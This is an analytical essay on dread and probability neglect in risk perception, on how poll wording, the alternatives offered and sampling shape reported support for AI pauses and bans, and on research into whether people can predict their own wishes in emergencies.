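The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards and found that two dimensions explained much of what frightened them. One is dread, which people feel about risks that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable and involuntary. The other is unfamiliarity, which is greatest for risks that are new, invisible or poorly understood. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts plane crashes with heart disease, which kills far more people but not all at once or in one place. An AI disaster would probably score high on both dimensions.

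Dread can change what people do as well as what they say. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated that 1,595 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because people drove to avoid flying. That is about six times the number of passengers (256) who died on the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes from October 2001 to September 2002 with the average for 1996 to 2000, allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected, with an average of 1.06 deaths in each.

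Su and colleagues challenged this explanation in 2009, as *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes. Americans drove 2.9% more in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier, but driving had typically grown by about that much each year since 1970. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse.

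Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with data from every state. In those three months, the monthly distance driven per inhabitant rose by 27.2 miles over the previous year, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. The increase was larger in states with more highway per person, and deaths rose most in the states where driving rose most. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11* (2009), Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions, and attributed 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 to travellers' response to the attacks. They estimated that this response eventually led to up to 2,300 driving deaths.

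Travellers' fear of flying after September 11 probably caused road deaths, but nobody can say exactly how many. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* examines whether Gigerenzer's earlier work committed the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. National totals don't show which drivers would otherwise have flown. Some people may also have driven to avoid slow new airport security checks rather than out of fear.

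The harm also depends on what people do instead. Ayton and colleagues found that after the July 2005 bombings of London's public transport, people made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys and cycled 10.6% more than expected. In the second half of that year, 214 more cyclists than expected were hurt or killed. Spaniards took fewer trains after the Madrid bombings of 2004, but they did not drive more, and road deaths fell. People who approve a precaution out of dread can similarly overlook the risks it creates. For example, a halt to AI training might delay a medicine.

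### Laws passed after a scare

Sunstein argues that governments often respond to public fear by passing laws without asking how likely the harm is. Residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State near an abandoned chemical dump, feared that the waste was making them ill. Health officials published studies that found little evidence of this, but the figures did not calm people and may have frightened them more. Congress later passed a law on cleaning up such sites, and Sunstein says it did so without carefully considering how likely the law was to bring any benefit.

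Sunstein's other examples include the "summer of the shark" in 2001, when officials adopted new regulations after heavy news coverage of shark attacks, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. After letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn, the government spent huge sums on protection. Sunstein accepts that some of these precautions were justified, because nobody knew how many more letters there might be.

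Sunstein admits that these cases do not prove that probability neglect caused the laws. Interest groups also pushed for them, and people may have overestimated the likelihood of harm because examples came easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Overestimating a probability is different from neglecting it. An accurate figure might change the mind of someone who thinks a shark attack is likely, but it won't help someone who isn't thinking about likelihood at all.

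Sunstein wants institutions that can resist short-term alarm, such as agencies that must compare costs with benefits. Writing an emergency law in a calm year could serve the same purpose, if people choose better when they are calm. But a government that wins support for the law by describing the worst case causes some of that alarm while people are deciding whether to approve it.

Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, recommends reminding people of real disasters when they are neglecting a serious danger. This may well be the best way to make them take precautions, but using it to get their consent risks replacing neglect with excessive fear.

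### When dread is reasonable

Slovic and others reply that the public's judgments of risk reflect more than bad arithmetic. Experts mostly count deaths, whereas other people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether anyone can control it and whether those who bear it are the ones who profit. These concerns are reasonable. A thousand deaths can destroy a town if they all happen there, but not if they are spread across a country, and human extinction would leave nobody to recover.

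In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concluded that sensible law should follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people's judgement. That goes too far if it means counting only deaths, but Slovic's reply doesn't justify probability neglect. If a woman thinks a dreaded death is ten times as bad as an ordinary one, she should pay ten times as much to avoid it at any given probability, but she should still pay far more to avoid a 99% chance of it than a 1% chance.

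Research by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein describes, found that people felt more threatened by nuclear waste than by radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was the same. They might defend that difference as fair, since a company produces the waste and nobody produces radon. But fairness cannot explain why they responded to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

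Ignoring a probability is easier to defend when nobody knows what it is. Sunstein accepts that, in such cases, people can reasonably choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. AI may be one of these cases. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists spend four months debating threats to humanity with "superforecasters", generalists chosen for their forecasting skill. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. This disagreement gives voters some excuse for distrusting every published estimate.

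Even so, she has to consider the worst outcome of each option. If a halt might let a less careful developer take the lead, the worst case could be just as bad with a halt as without one. The rule would then give her no reason to prefer either option, and she would have to ask which disaster was more likely.

### Fear of AI

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* answers several of them, including the editors of *Nature*. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that supplies people for research, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

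Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

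This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out an individual reader's other worries. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, or about what governments choose to fund. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

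Participants also thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones, so they could tell likelihoods apart when asked. Yet they rated the impact of both similarly, perhaps because they didn't take extinction literally or because a ten-point scale can't show how much worse it would be. Warnings of extinction may not win much support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while risks to jobs and children had the most.

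Yet when pollsters ask Americans directly about human survival, most say they are worried. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

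The 73% who were concerned did not say how likely they thought the threat was. Concern is warranted whether someone puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has asked Americans how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%.

Even those numbers may depend heavily on how people are asked for them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, as Williams notes. When 912 of them answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. A follow-up survey of the same sample asked for odds in the form "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

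The examples of rare events may have led people to give tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale may lead them to give whole ones. Few of these graduates could have had a firm probability in mind. If a system that crossed the threshold had a 2% chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 billion, twice the cost of the halt. At 1 in 30 million, it would be about $170,000.

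### Consent at any probability

A pollster could test whether supporters of the 90-day law have weighed the risk. She could tell half the sample that a system crossing the threshold would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster, and the other half that the chance was 1 in 10,000. If support was 60% in the first group and 25% in the second, the public would be taking probability into account, and legislators could use that judgement. If support was 60% in both, many people in the second group would have approved a halt that cost a hundred times the expected loss it prevented. They might have disbelieved the figure or simply wanted to avoid the disaster.

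Legislators can't avoid probability in the same way, because they must choose the capability threshold. If they set it low, the government will halt training for many systems that would probably have done no harm, while a high threshold limits it to halting the most dangerous ones, perhaps too late. People who support the law because they have pictured the worst case may support it wherever the threshold is. A minister could cite the same 60% for a law that stops training once in twenty years or for one that stops it every year, although those supporters had never considered when a halt would be justified.

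## How question wording changes support for AI pauses and superintelligence bans

Polls taken between the summer of 2025 and the autumn of 2026 found that anywhere from 21% to 67% of Americans wanted to stop the development of more powerful AI. Changing opinion can't explain most of that range, because one survey found both 21% and 63% in the same two days. Pollsters choose how to word a question, which alternatives to the policy to offer, whether to mention a downside and what to call "AI". For a pause or a ban, the alternatives offered have affected support far more than the wording.

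It also helps to know who ran a poll and how they found people to answer it. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for example from a list of addresses. Weighting can make an opt-in sample match the country's mix of ages and education levels, but it can't easily correct for other ways that people who sign up for surveys differ from people who don't.

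### One pause in several versions

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 3 April YouGov (2023), a polling company with a large opt-in panel, asked 20,810 Americans about it. YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of those polled, 69% supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" and 13% opposed it.

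That question presented only one side's case. Later in April, YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment, giving three random groups different wordings of one question. Support was 58% in the group that got the bare question, 61% in the group that first heard about the letter, and 60% in the group that heard about both the letter and some opposition to it.

Differences that small could be due to chance. If a pollster divides 1,000 people into three groups, two of them can easily differ by 7 points even when the wording has no effect, so an experiment of that size could rule out a large effect but not a modest one. Support among those who heard about the letter was 8 points lower than it had been on 3 April, when YouGov asked much the same question. That gap probably came from something other than wording, such as who happened to answer that day.

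Rethink Priorities asked its own version of the question the same month, surveying 2,444 adults from Prolific's opt-in pool and adjusting the results to match the population. Its wording mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. The survey found 51% in favour, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 74% in the YouGov version that mentioned opposition.

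Comparing two pollsters is a rough way to measure the effect of wording, though. Rethink Priorities also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 70% said yes. Monmouth University had asked almost the same question three months earlier and got 55%.

Adding detail to a question doesn't always reduce support for slowing AI. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* cites two versions of a 2023 AI Policy Institute question about the pace of AI development. In the short version, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. In the more detailed version, 72% still preferred to slow it down, while the share who preferred to speed it up rose to 15%.

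YouGov first asked about a pause less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and Rethink Priorities warned that some answers to such questions might be "pseudo-opinions" on an unfamiliar subject. It also found that party affiliation made no clear difference to support for a pause, although it did affect support for regulation. One explanation it offers is that people imagined companies pausing voluntarily. If so, their answers don't show that they would support a law requiring a pause.

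### What people choose between

The 21% and 63% figures come from the same survey, reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute wrote and ran the survey in June 2026, with 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels. Several questions were forced choices, in which voters had to pick one of two policies or say they weren't sure.

Voters compared three AI policies. A temporary ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until research had proved them safe. Mandatory standards would require companies to build safeguards into their most advanced systems. No regulation would leave users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to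 8%.

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was standards instead of nothing. That may look like the instability that made Converse doubt whether people had opinions at all, but it needn't be. A public that never changed its mind would give almost the same answers if people ranked the three policies like this:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Standards, ban, no regulation | 42% |
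| Ban, standards, no regulation | 21% |
| Standards, no regulation, ban | 15% |
| No regulation, standards, ban | 8% |
| Not sure | 14% |

In this invented public, as in the survey, 63% prefer a ban to no regulation, 21% prefer a ban to standards, and 78% prefer standards to no regulation. The only sizeable difference is that 23% prefer no regulation to a ban, compared with 17% in the survey, where more people were unsure about that pair. Nobody outside the institute can check how individual voters ranked the policies. The institute gave different wordings of some questions to different parts of the sample, and doesn't specify which questions.

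If most voters do rank the policies this way, the 63% reflects a real opinion, but mainly about having no rules. The AI Policy Institute also interprets it as a rejection of the unregulated option more than a call for prohibition. A campaigner for a ban could quote the 63% and an AI company the 21%, and both would be reporting the survey accurately.

The question's wording favors standards over a ban. The full text in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) describes safeguards that would prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. It doesn't mention any drawbacks or the possibility that the safeguards could fail. A voter who believes this description has little reason to want a ban as well. She might choose differently if she learned that some researchers doubt anyone yet knows how to build such safeguards.

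In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is also a temporary prohibition, although it covers fewer systems than the ban that only 21% chose over standards. But the statement did not use the word "ban" or offer an alternative, and some people will agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable. Some voters may also have thought a company would demonstrate control by meeting strict standards, so they could agree with the statement and still choose standards over a ban.

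The institute found that changing the alternative shifted support less for a local ban on data centres than for a ban on powerful AI. 57% wanted to ban new data centres from their community when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards on the AI, which 47% chose. The shift may have been smaller because the safeguards covered safety, transparency and jobs but not the electricity a data centre uses.

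### One proposal or four

Most questions about a pause have offered no alternative. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", and 16% opposed it. Verasight, a survey company, paid for this poll itself in summer 2025. It recruits its panel partly by random sampling and partly through online targeting.

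Two months later Bryson Gillette polled 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, using text messages and an online panel. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. The poll's other 64% figure, the share who were not "bought in" to superhuman AI, comes from a different question.

The poll also found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both that and a pause. They may have wanted a pause first and regulation afterwards. Among people who knew least about what AI can already do, heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular options, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development, which is harder to reconcile. Some people apparently approve conflicting proposals when they can approve each one separately.

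In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose one of four options for what AI companies should do. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A poll published the same month in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

| Poll | Choice offered | Support for stopping | Who ran or paid for it | Sample |
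|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 2025 | For or against a pause | 67% | Verasight | Part random, part online recruitment |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | For or against a pause | 64% | Future of Life Institute | Text messages and online panel |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban or no regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute | Opt-in |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Stop, slow down or two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University | Random telephone numbers |
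| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Ban or mandatory standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute | Opt-in |

These polls also differ in date and in the systems they cover, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the effect of offering alternatives. But support for stopping is a little under two thirds whenever the only other choice is to do nothing, and no more than 30% when people can choose something milder. Much of the support for a pause probably comes from people who want AI to slow down and choose a pause because the poll offers no milder option.

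Who paid for a poll seems to explain little of this variation. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and Verasight sells surveys, but their results for a pause were only 3 points apart. The institute's interest shows more clearly in how it publicized its poll. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In the institute's press release, which Hardin wrote, Max Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% includes the roughly 11% of respondents who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, and the 16% whose views Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous.

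### Slowing down at a price

Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards, which 86% supported, included the words "even if it slows down AI development". Most Americans don't regard a slowdown as a drawback, because they already think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The AP-NORC Center conducted that poll in September 2026 using a probability panel of 2,140 people. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 6 in 10 registered voters similarly said the use of AI was moving too quickly, while 6% said too slowly.

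Many people would mind if slowing AI meant falling behind China. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a *Politico* poll from September 2026 in which 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet the same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Donald Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

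A Fox News poll nine months earlier also mentioned China but got a very different result. In that poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Opinion may have changed in the meantime, but the questions also differed. *Politico* asked voters whether they would accept the risk of China overtaking the United States, while Fox presented staying ahead as a benefit of rushing, so voters could choose caution without accepting that risk.

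When people rate goals one at a time, they don't have to choose between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These ratings show which goal more people consider important, but not which they would choose if the two conflicted.

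The voters who preferred standards in the AI Policy Institute survey also cared about the competition. When asked for their main goal in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Shared safety standards with other countries had 55% support, the lowest of any safety measure that the institute asked people to support or oppose. Before answering, voters had read that adversaries such as China might continue without restrictions and that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies, so it isn't clear which argument reduced support.

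### The slaughterhouse ban

Polls about slaughterhouses show how misleading support for a ban can be when pollsters don't mention what people would lose. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a research group interested in the treatment of animals, found that 47% of American adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, although the great majority of Americans eat meat. Economists at Oklahoma State University doubted the result, but got almost the same figure when they repeated the question. When they then asked the supporters whether they had known that people couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses, about a quarter said they had not.

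The other three quarters said they had known, but few can have been living as if they wanted meat to disappear. Researchers who later tried to replicate the finding found much lower support, close to 15%. The question was about closing an industry the original respondents relied on, but they were probably expressing sympathy for animals, which is a real opinion.

Explaining the consequences would probably reduce support for an AI pause less than support for a slaughterhouse ban. A slaughterhouse ban would take away meat, which most people buy every week, while a pause would delay systems nobody has used. Some people may also back a slaughterhouse ban because opposing animal cruelty seems like the respectable answer, and there is less reason to expect such pressure in a question about AI.

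People may find a pause easy to accept because its costs, such as delays to future medicines, are hard to picture. Bans look less attractive when they affect familiar work. The Argument, an American magazine, found that voters opposed a ban on automation for most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing.

### What people take "AI" to mean

A 2025 Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly divided, 42% to 41%, on whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In a Pew survey the same year, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, tried to find out why these results differed so much. In October 2025 it asked 500 adults whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what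 they had been thinking of when they answered.

Most respondents had thought only about their own use of tools such as ChatGPT. Of this group, 62% saw more benefits, while 10% disagreed. The other 36% of respondents had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or weaker privacy. Only 31% of them saw more benefits, while 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind, but its evidence can't show that because it did not randomly assign people to think about themselves or about society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention job losses when the interviewer asked for an explanation. The question was also about AI products, not a pause. Still, a supporter of "pausing AI" who was picturing a chatbot probably meant something different from one who was picturing an autonomous weapon.

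How a question describes AI can have a similar effect. In early 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine something more frightening, although its own question also offered a wider range of answers.

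The Future of Life Institute's poll provides a closer comparison because it asked the same people about two kinds of AI. It described "expert-level" AI as able to do many tasks as well as skilled humans, and "superhuman" AI as far exceeding the best of them. For expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it, and 40% would wait until it was proven safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, the figures were 30% and 34%. Outright refusal was nearly twice as common for superhuman AI, but the total who wanted no development under present conditions was only slightly higher, at 64% compared with 57%.

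Pollsters have defined the scope of a pause differently. YouGov asked about "some kinds" of development, and Verasight about systems that outperform humans at most tasks. The AI Policy Institute's ban covered anything more powerful than existing systems, which could rule out the next routine upgrade to a chatbot. That breadth may have put some voters off, but it cannot explain why support for the ban was 63% when the poll offered one alternative and 21% when it offered another, since the ban was equally broad both times.

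### The same totals from different people

People may give the same answer to differently worded questions and still change their minds later. The best recent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre interviewed 1,330 adults from a probability panel in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times.

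General views of AI changed little. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% in the first round to 68% in the second, and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%. Neither change was statistically significant. The trends in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which surveyed a new sample each time, also show lasting demand for regulation. In April 2025, 69% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% did in March 2026.

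Totals can stay steady even when people change their answers, so as few as 33% of people could have said "too little" both times. The Annenberg centre could calculate the true figure because it surveyed the same people again, but it published correlations between their first and second answers for only four questions, none of them about regulation.

The correlation between people's answers in the two interviews was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often they had used AI in the past month. AI use is an imperfect benchmark because some people's use had changed between interviews. But if people's views on AI's future were almost as steady as reports of their own recent behaviour, most of them can't have been guessing. The 0.64 slightly overstates how steady the public's views were, because it leaves out about one person in eight, mostly those who weren't sure in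 one interview or the other. The four months between interviews is also a much shorter gap than the two years between Converse's.

Views on data centres were less settled. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and the correlation between people's two answers was 0.55. Some people must have moved much further than others, or in the opposite direction, because a uniform rise in opposition would not have lowered the correlation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* mentions protests in dozens of states, and decisions by New York and Texas to pause permits for large data centres.

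A local dispute can change many people's minds about a specific project within four months without changing their general view of AI. Opinion of an emergency law could change just as quickly once the government uses it.

No pollster appears to have published a survey that asked the same people twice about an AI pause or ban. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, planned to re-survey Americans who had said in 2018 whether AI needed careful management, but that question was about a general principle, not a ban.

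### Slower, with binding safeguards

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, under rules that companies must follow. Pollsters have found this with both opt-in and probability samples, whether campaigners, universities or news organisations paid for the polls. The AI Policy Institute asked about government oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Only 50% of voters under 35 preferred a required safety review to a voluntary one, compared with 65% of all voters. Support for slowing down is weaker when it might mean falling behind China.

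Agreeing in principle that AI should develop more slowly doesn't settle how much more slowly, which systems the rules should cover or who should enforce them.

A majority supports a ban when the alternative is no regulation, but not when people can choose binding standards or a slower pace instead. A committed minority remains, since 21% chose a ban even when standards were an option, and 30% chose to stop in Quinnipiac's question.

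Support for a ban limited to superintelligence may depend less on question wording. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% rejected superhuman AI or wanted to wait for proof of safety, even though they could have chosen to let development go ahead. But the broader ban lost its majority when people could choose binding standards instead, and pollsters don't seem to have offered that choice for the narrower ban.

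The 90-day halt to AI training could fall on either side of this line. It stops training, but only briefly, and like a safety standard, it applies only when a system crosses a threshold set in advance. A pollster could call it an "off switch", which 86% of voters said they wanted for the most powerful systems, or a temporary pause, which 67% favoured in Verasight's poll. If the pollster instead said that it would make training illegal for the time being, and offered mandatory standards as an alternative, support might be closer to 21%. All three descriptions would be roughly accurate, so a minister seeking the public's consent could choose the first, and a company that wanted to avoid the halt could choose the last.

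## Whether people can predict what they will want in an emergency

Someone who approves a curfew in a quiet year is predicting that she will still think it worth staying indoors after an attack. A pollster can't find out whether she is right by wording the question better. Psychologists have studied how well people predict their own wishes about smaller events, and doctors have studied patients who choose treatments before they need them.

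### Hot and cold states

The economist George Loewenstein calls fear, pain, hunger and craving "hot" states, and calm a "cold" one. He argues that people in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state will change what they want and do. People in a hot state don't notice how much the feeling is affecting them, so they expect to go on wanting what they want now. He calls both errors the hot-cold empathy gap.

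*Hot-cold empathy gap* describes an experiment in which smokers predicted how much they would value smoking in a later session. Those who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction undervalued it, while those who were craving one did not. Smokers know what craving is like, so inexperience can't explain the error. If the same is true of fear, having lived through one attack may not help people predict what they will want during the next.

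People also misjudge each other in this way. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, propose that people judge someone in a different emotional state by first imagining how they would react themselves, then adjusting for the differences between them and the other person. A calm official drafting an emergency plan may therefore misjudge how a frightened public will react because she has wrongly predicted how she would react if she were frightened.

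### How long a feeling lasts

Researchers in a separate field, affective forecasting, study how well people predict their feelings rather than their choices. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* notes that people are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad. But Wilson and Gilbert (2005) argue in *Affective Forecasting* that people often overestimate how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last, an error they call the impact bias.

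One cause is focalism, the tendency to concentrate on a single event and forget everything else that will be going on. College football fans overestimated how much a win or a loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how much they would think about the game. When researchers first had fans consider how they would spend the days after the game, the error shrank but did not disappear.

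The other cause is that people overlook how well they adapt. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compares the mental habits that soften bad news to an immune system that people don't know they have. In six studies, participants overestimated how long they would feel bad after setbacks such as a break-up, an election defeat or a job rejection.

Loewenstein found that people underestimate how much emotion will affect their choices, while Wilson and Gilbert found that they overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect their feelings. A man can fail to foresee that fear will make him accept a curfew on the first night, and also wrongly expect the curfew to make him miserable for months. Both errors would lead him to reject in advance a curfew that he would later accept. But he may also underestimate how lonely or angry he will be in the fifth week, and how much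 he will want to break the rules.

### A dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that a confusing question had led researchers to exaggerate the impact bias. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. After the event, researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues thought that people making the prediction took the question to mean how they would feel when thinking about the event.

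They tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, McCain's supporters predicted that an Obama victory would leave them at about 3 on a nine-point scale of happiness. Just after the election, those asked about their happiness in general were much happier than that, while those asked how they felt about Obama's victory were about as unhappy as they had predicted. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general. Some of the 0.89 reflects the large difference between the two camps, since anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have roughly guessed how that student would feel about the result.

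In a separate test, at least three quarters of the students who received the general question said they took it to be about the election result. Clarifying the question also made predictions more accurate. Students who got a lower exam grade than they expected had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.94 points on average. The error was 0.63 points among those who had first answered a question about the grade itself and another about whether it would affect their overall mood.

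Levine and colleagues then combined 84 earlier studies with a total of 9,870 participants. When researchers asked people how they felt in general some time after an event, their predictions had been too extreme by an average of 0.80 standard deviations, a large error. When researchers asked how people felt about the event itself, or asked immediately after it, the average error ranged from roughly zero to 0.37, and none of these averages was clearly different from zero.

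Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out contrary studies, classified others badly, miscoded some and included experiments designed to reduce the bias. After their corrections, the average error for questions about the event itself was about half a standard deviation. Levine and colleagues defended their coding in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), but acknowledged that people sometimes misjudge their feelings about events too. Each of the disputed averages came from only seven studies, so a few coding decisions could change it a lot.

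In a new experiment included in their reply, people who had read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the whole article averaged 4.33 immediately afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance, and 2.93 after a two-minute neutral video. People seem to have predicted roughly how bad they would feel at first, but not how quickly the feeling would fade.

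Replications of the original findings would help to settle the matter, but recent work addresses related questions instead. In 2025 Chin and Feldman repeated a study that found people feel more strongly about an event before it happens than afterwards. FORRT's *Looking forward, looking back*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a mixed outcome in which the finding held for menstruation but only partly for Thanksgiving and holidays.

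Studies of the September 11, 2001 attacks are more relevant to public emergencies. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries a few months before and a few months after the attacks. Their everyday moods were no different, yet they reported feeling intensely anxious, sad and angry about the attacks. Using a ten-year study, Dore and colleagues (2016) found that people's predictions of how they would feel about the attacks in later years were very accurate. But these people already knew what had happened, whereas a voter asked about a future attack has to imagine it.

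People may be fairly good at predicting how frightening an event will be when they are thinking about it, but they are worse at predicting how much of their lives will carry on as before. A pollster could reduce that error by asking people to imagine an ordinary Tuesday in the third week of a curfew, including work, meals and children, before asking whether they would support the curfew.

### Childbirth and chemotherapy

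People can predict their feelings more easily than their choices, and the best evidence on choices comes from medicine. In 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski published a study that asked 18 women about anaesthesia before, during and after childbirth. Beforehand, most wanted to avoid it. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) report in *Enough* that preferences were fairly stable until active labour began, then shifted towards avoiding pain. After the birth they shifted again, towards doing without anaesthesia next time.

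Eighteen women from a natural childbirth class can't represent all mothers. But if these women had changed their minds during labour because they had learned how much it hurts, they should have still wanted anaesthesia for the next birth. Instead, they went back to wanting to avoid it. Perhaps they really valued avoiding anaesthesia, and pain had temporarily overridden that preference. Or perhaps, now that the pain had gone, they were underestimating it again.

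Serious illness also changes what people will accept. In 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would undergo a gruelling course of chemotherapy to gain three months of life. Among cancer patients, 42% said they would, compared with 10% of healthy people, 6% of cancer doctors who specialised in drug treatment and none of those who specialised in radiotherapy. The doctors had seen many patients make this choice, but that experience evidently didn't bring their answers close to the patients'.

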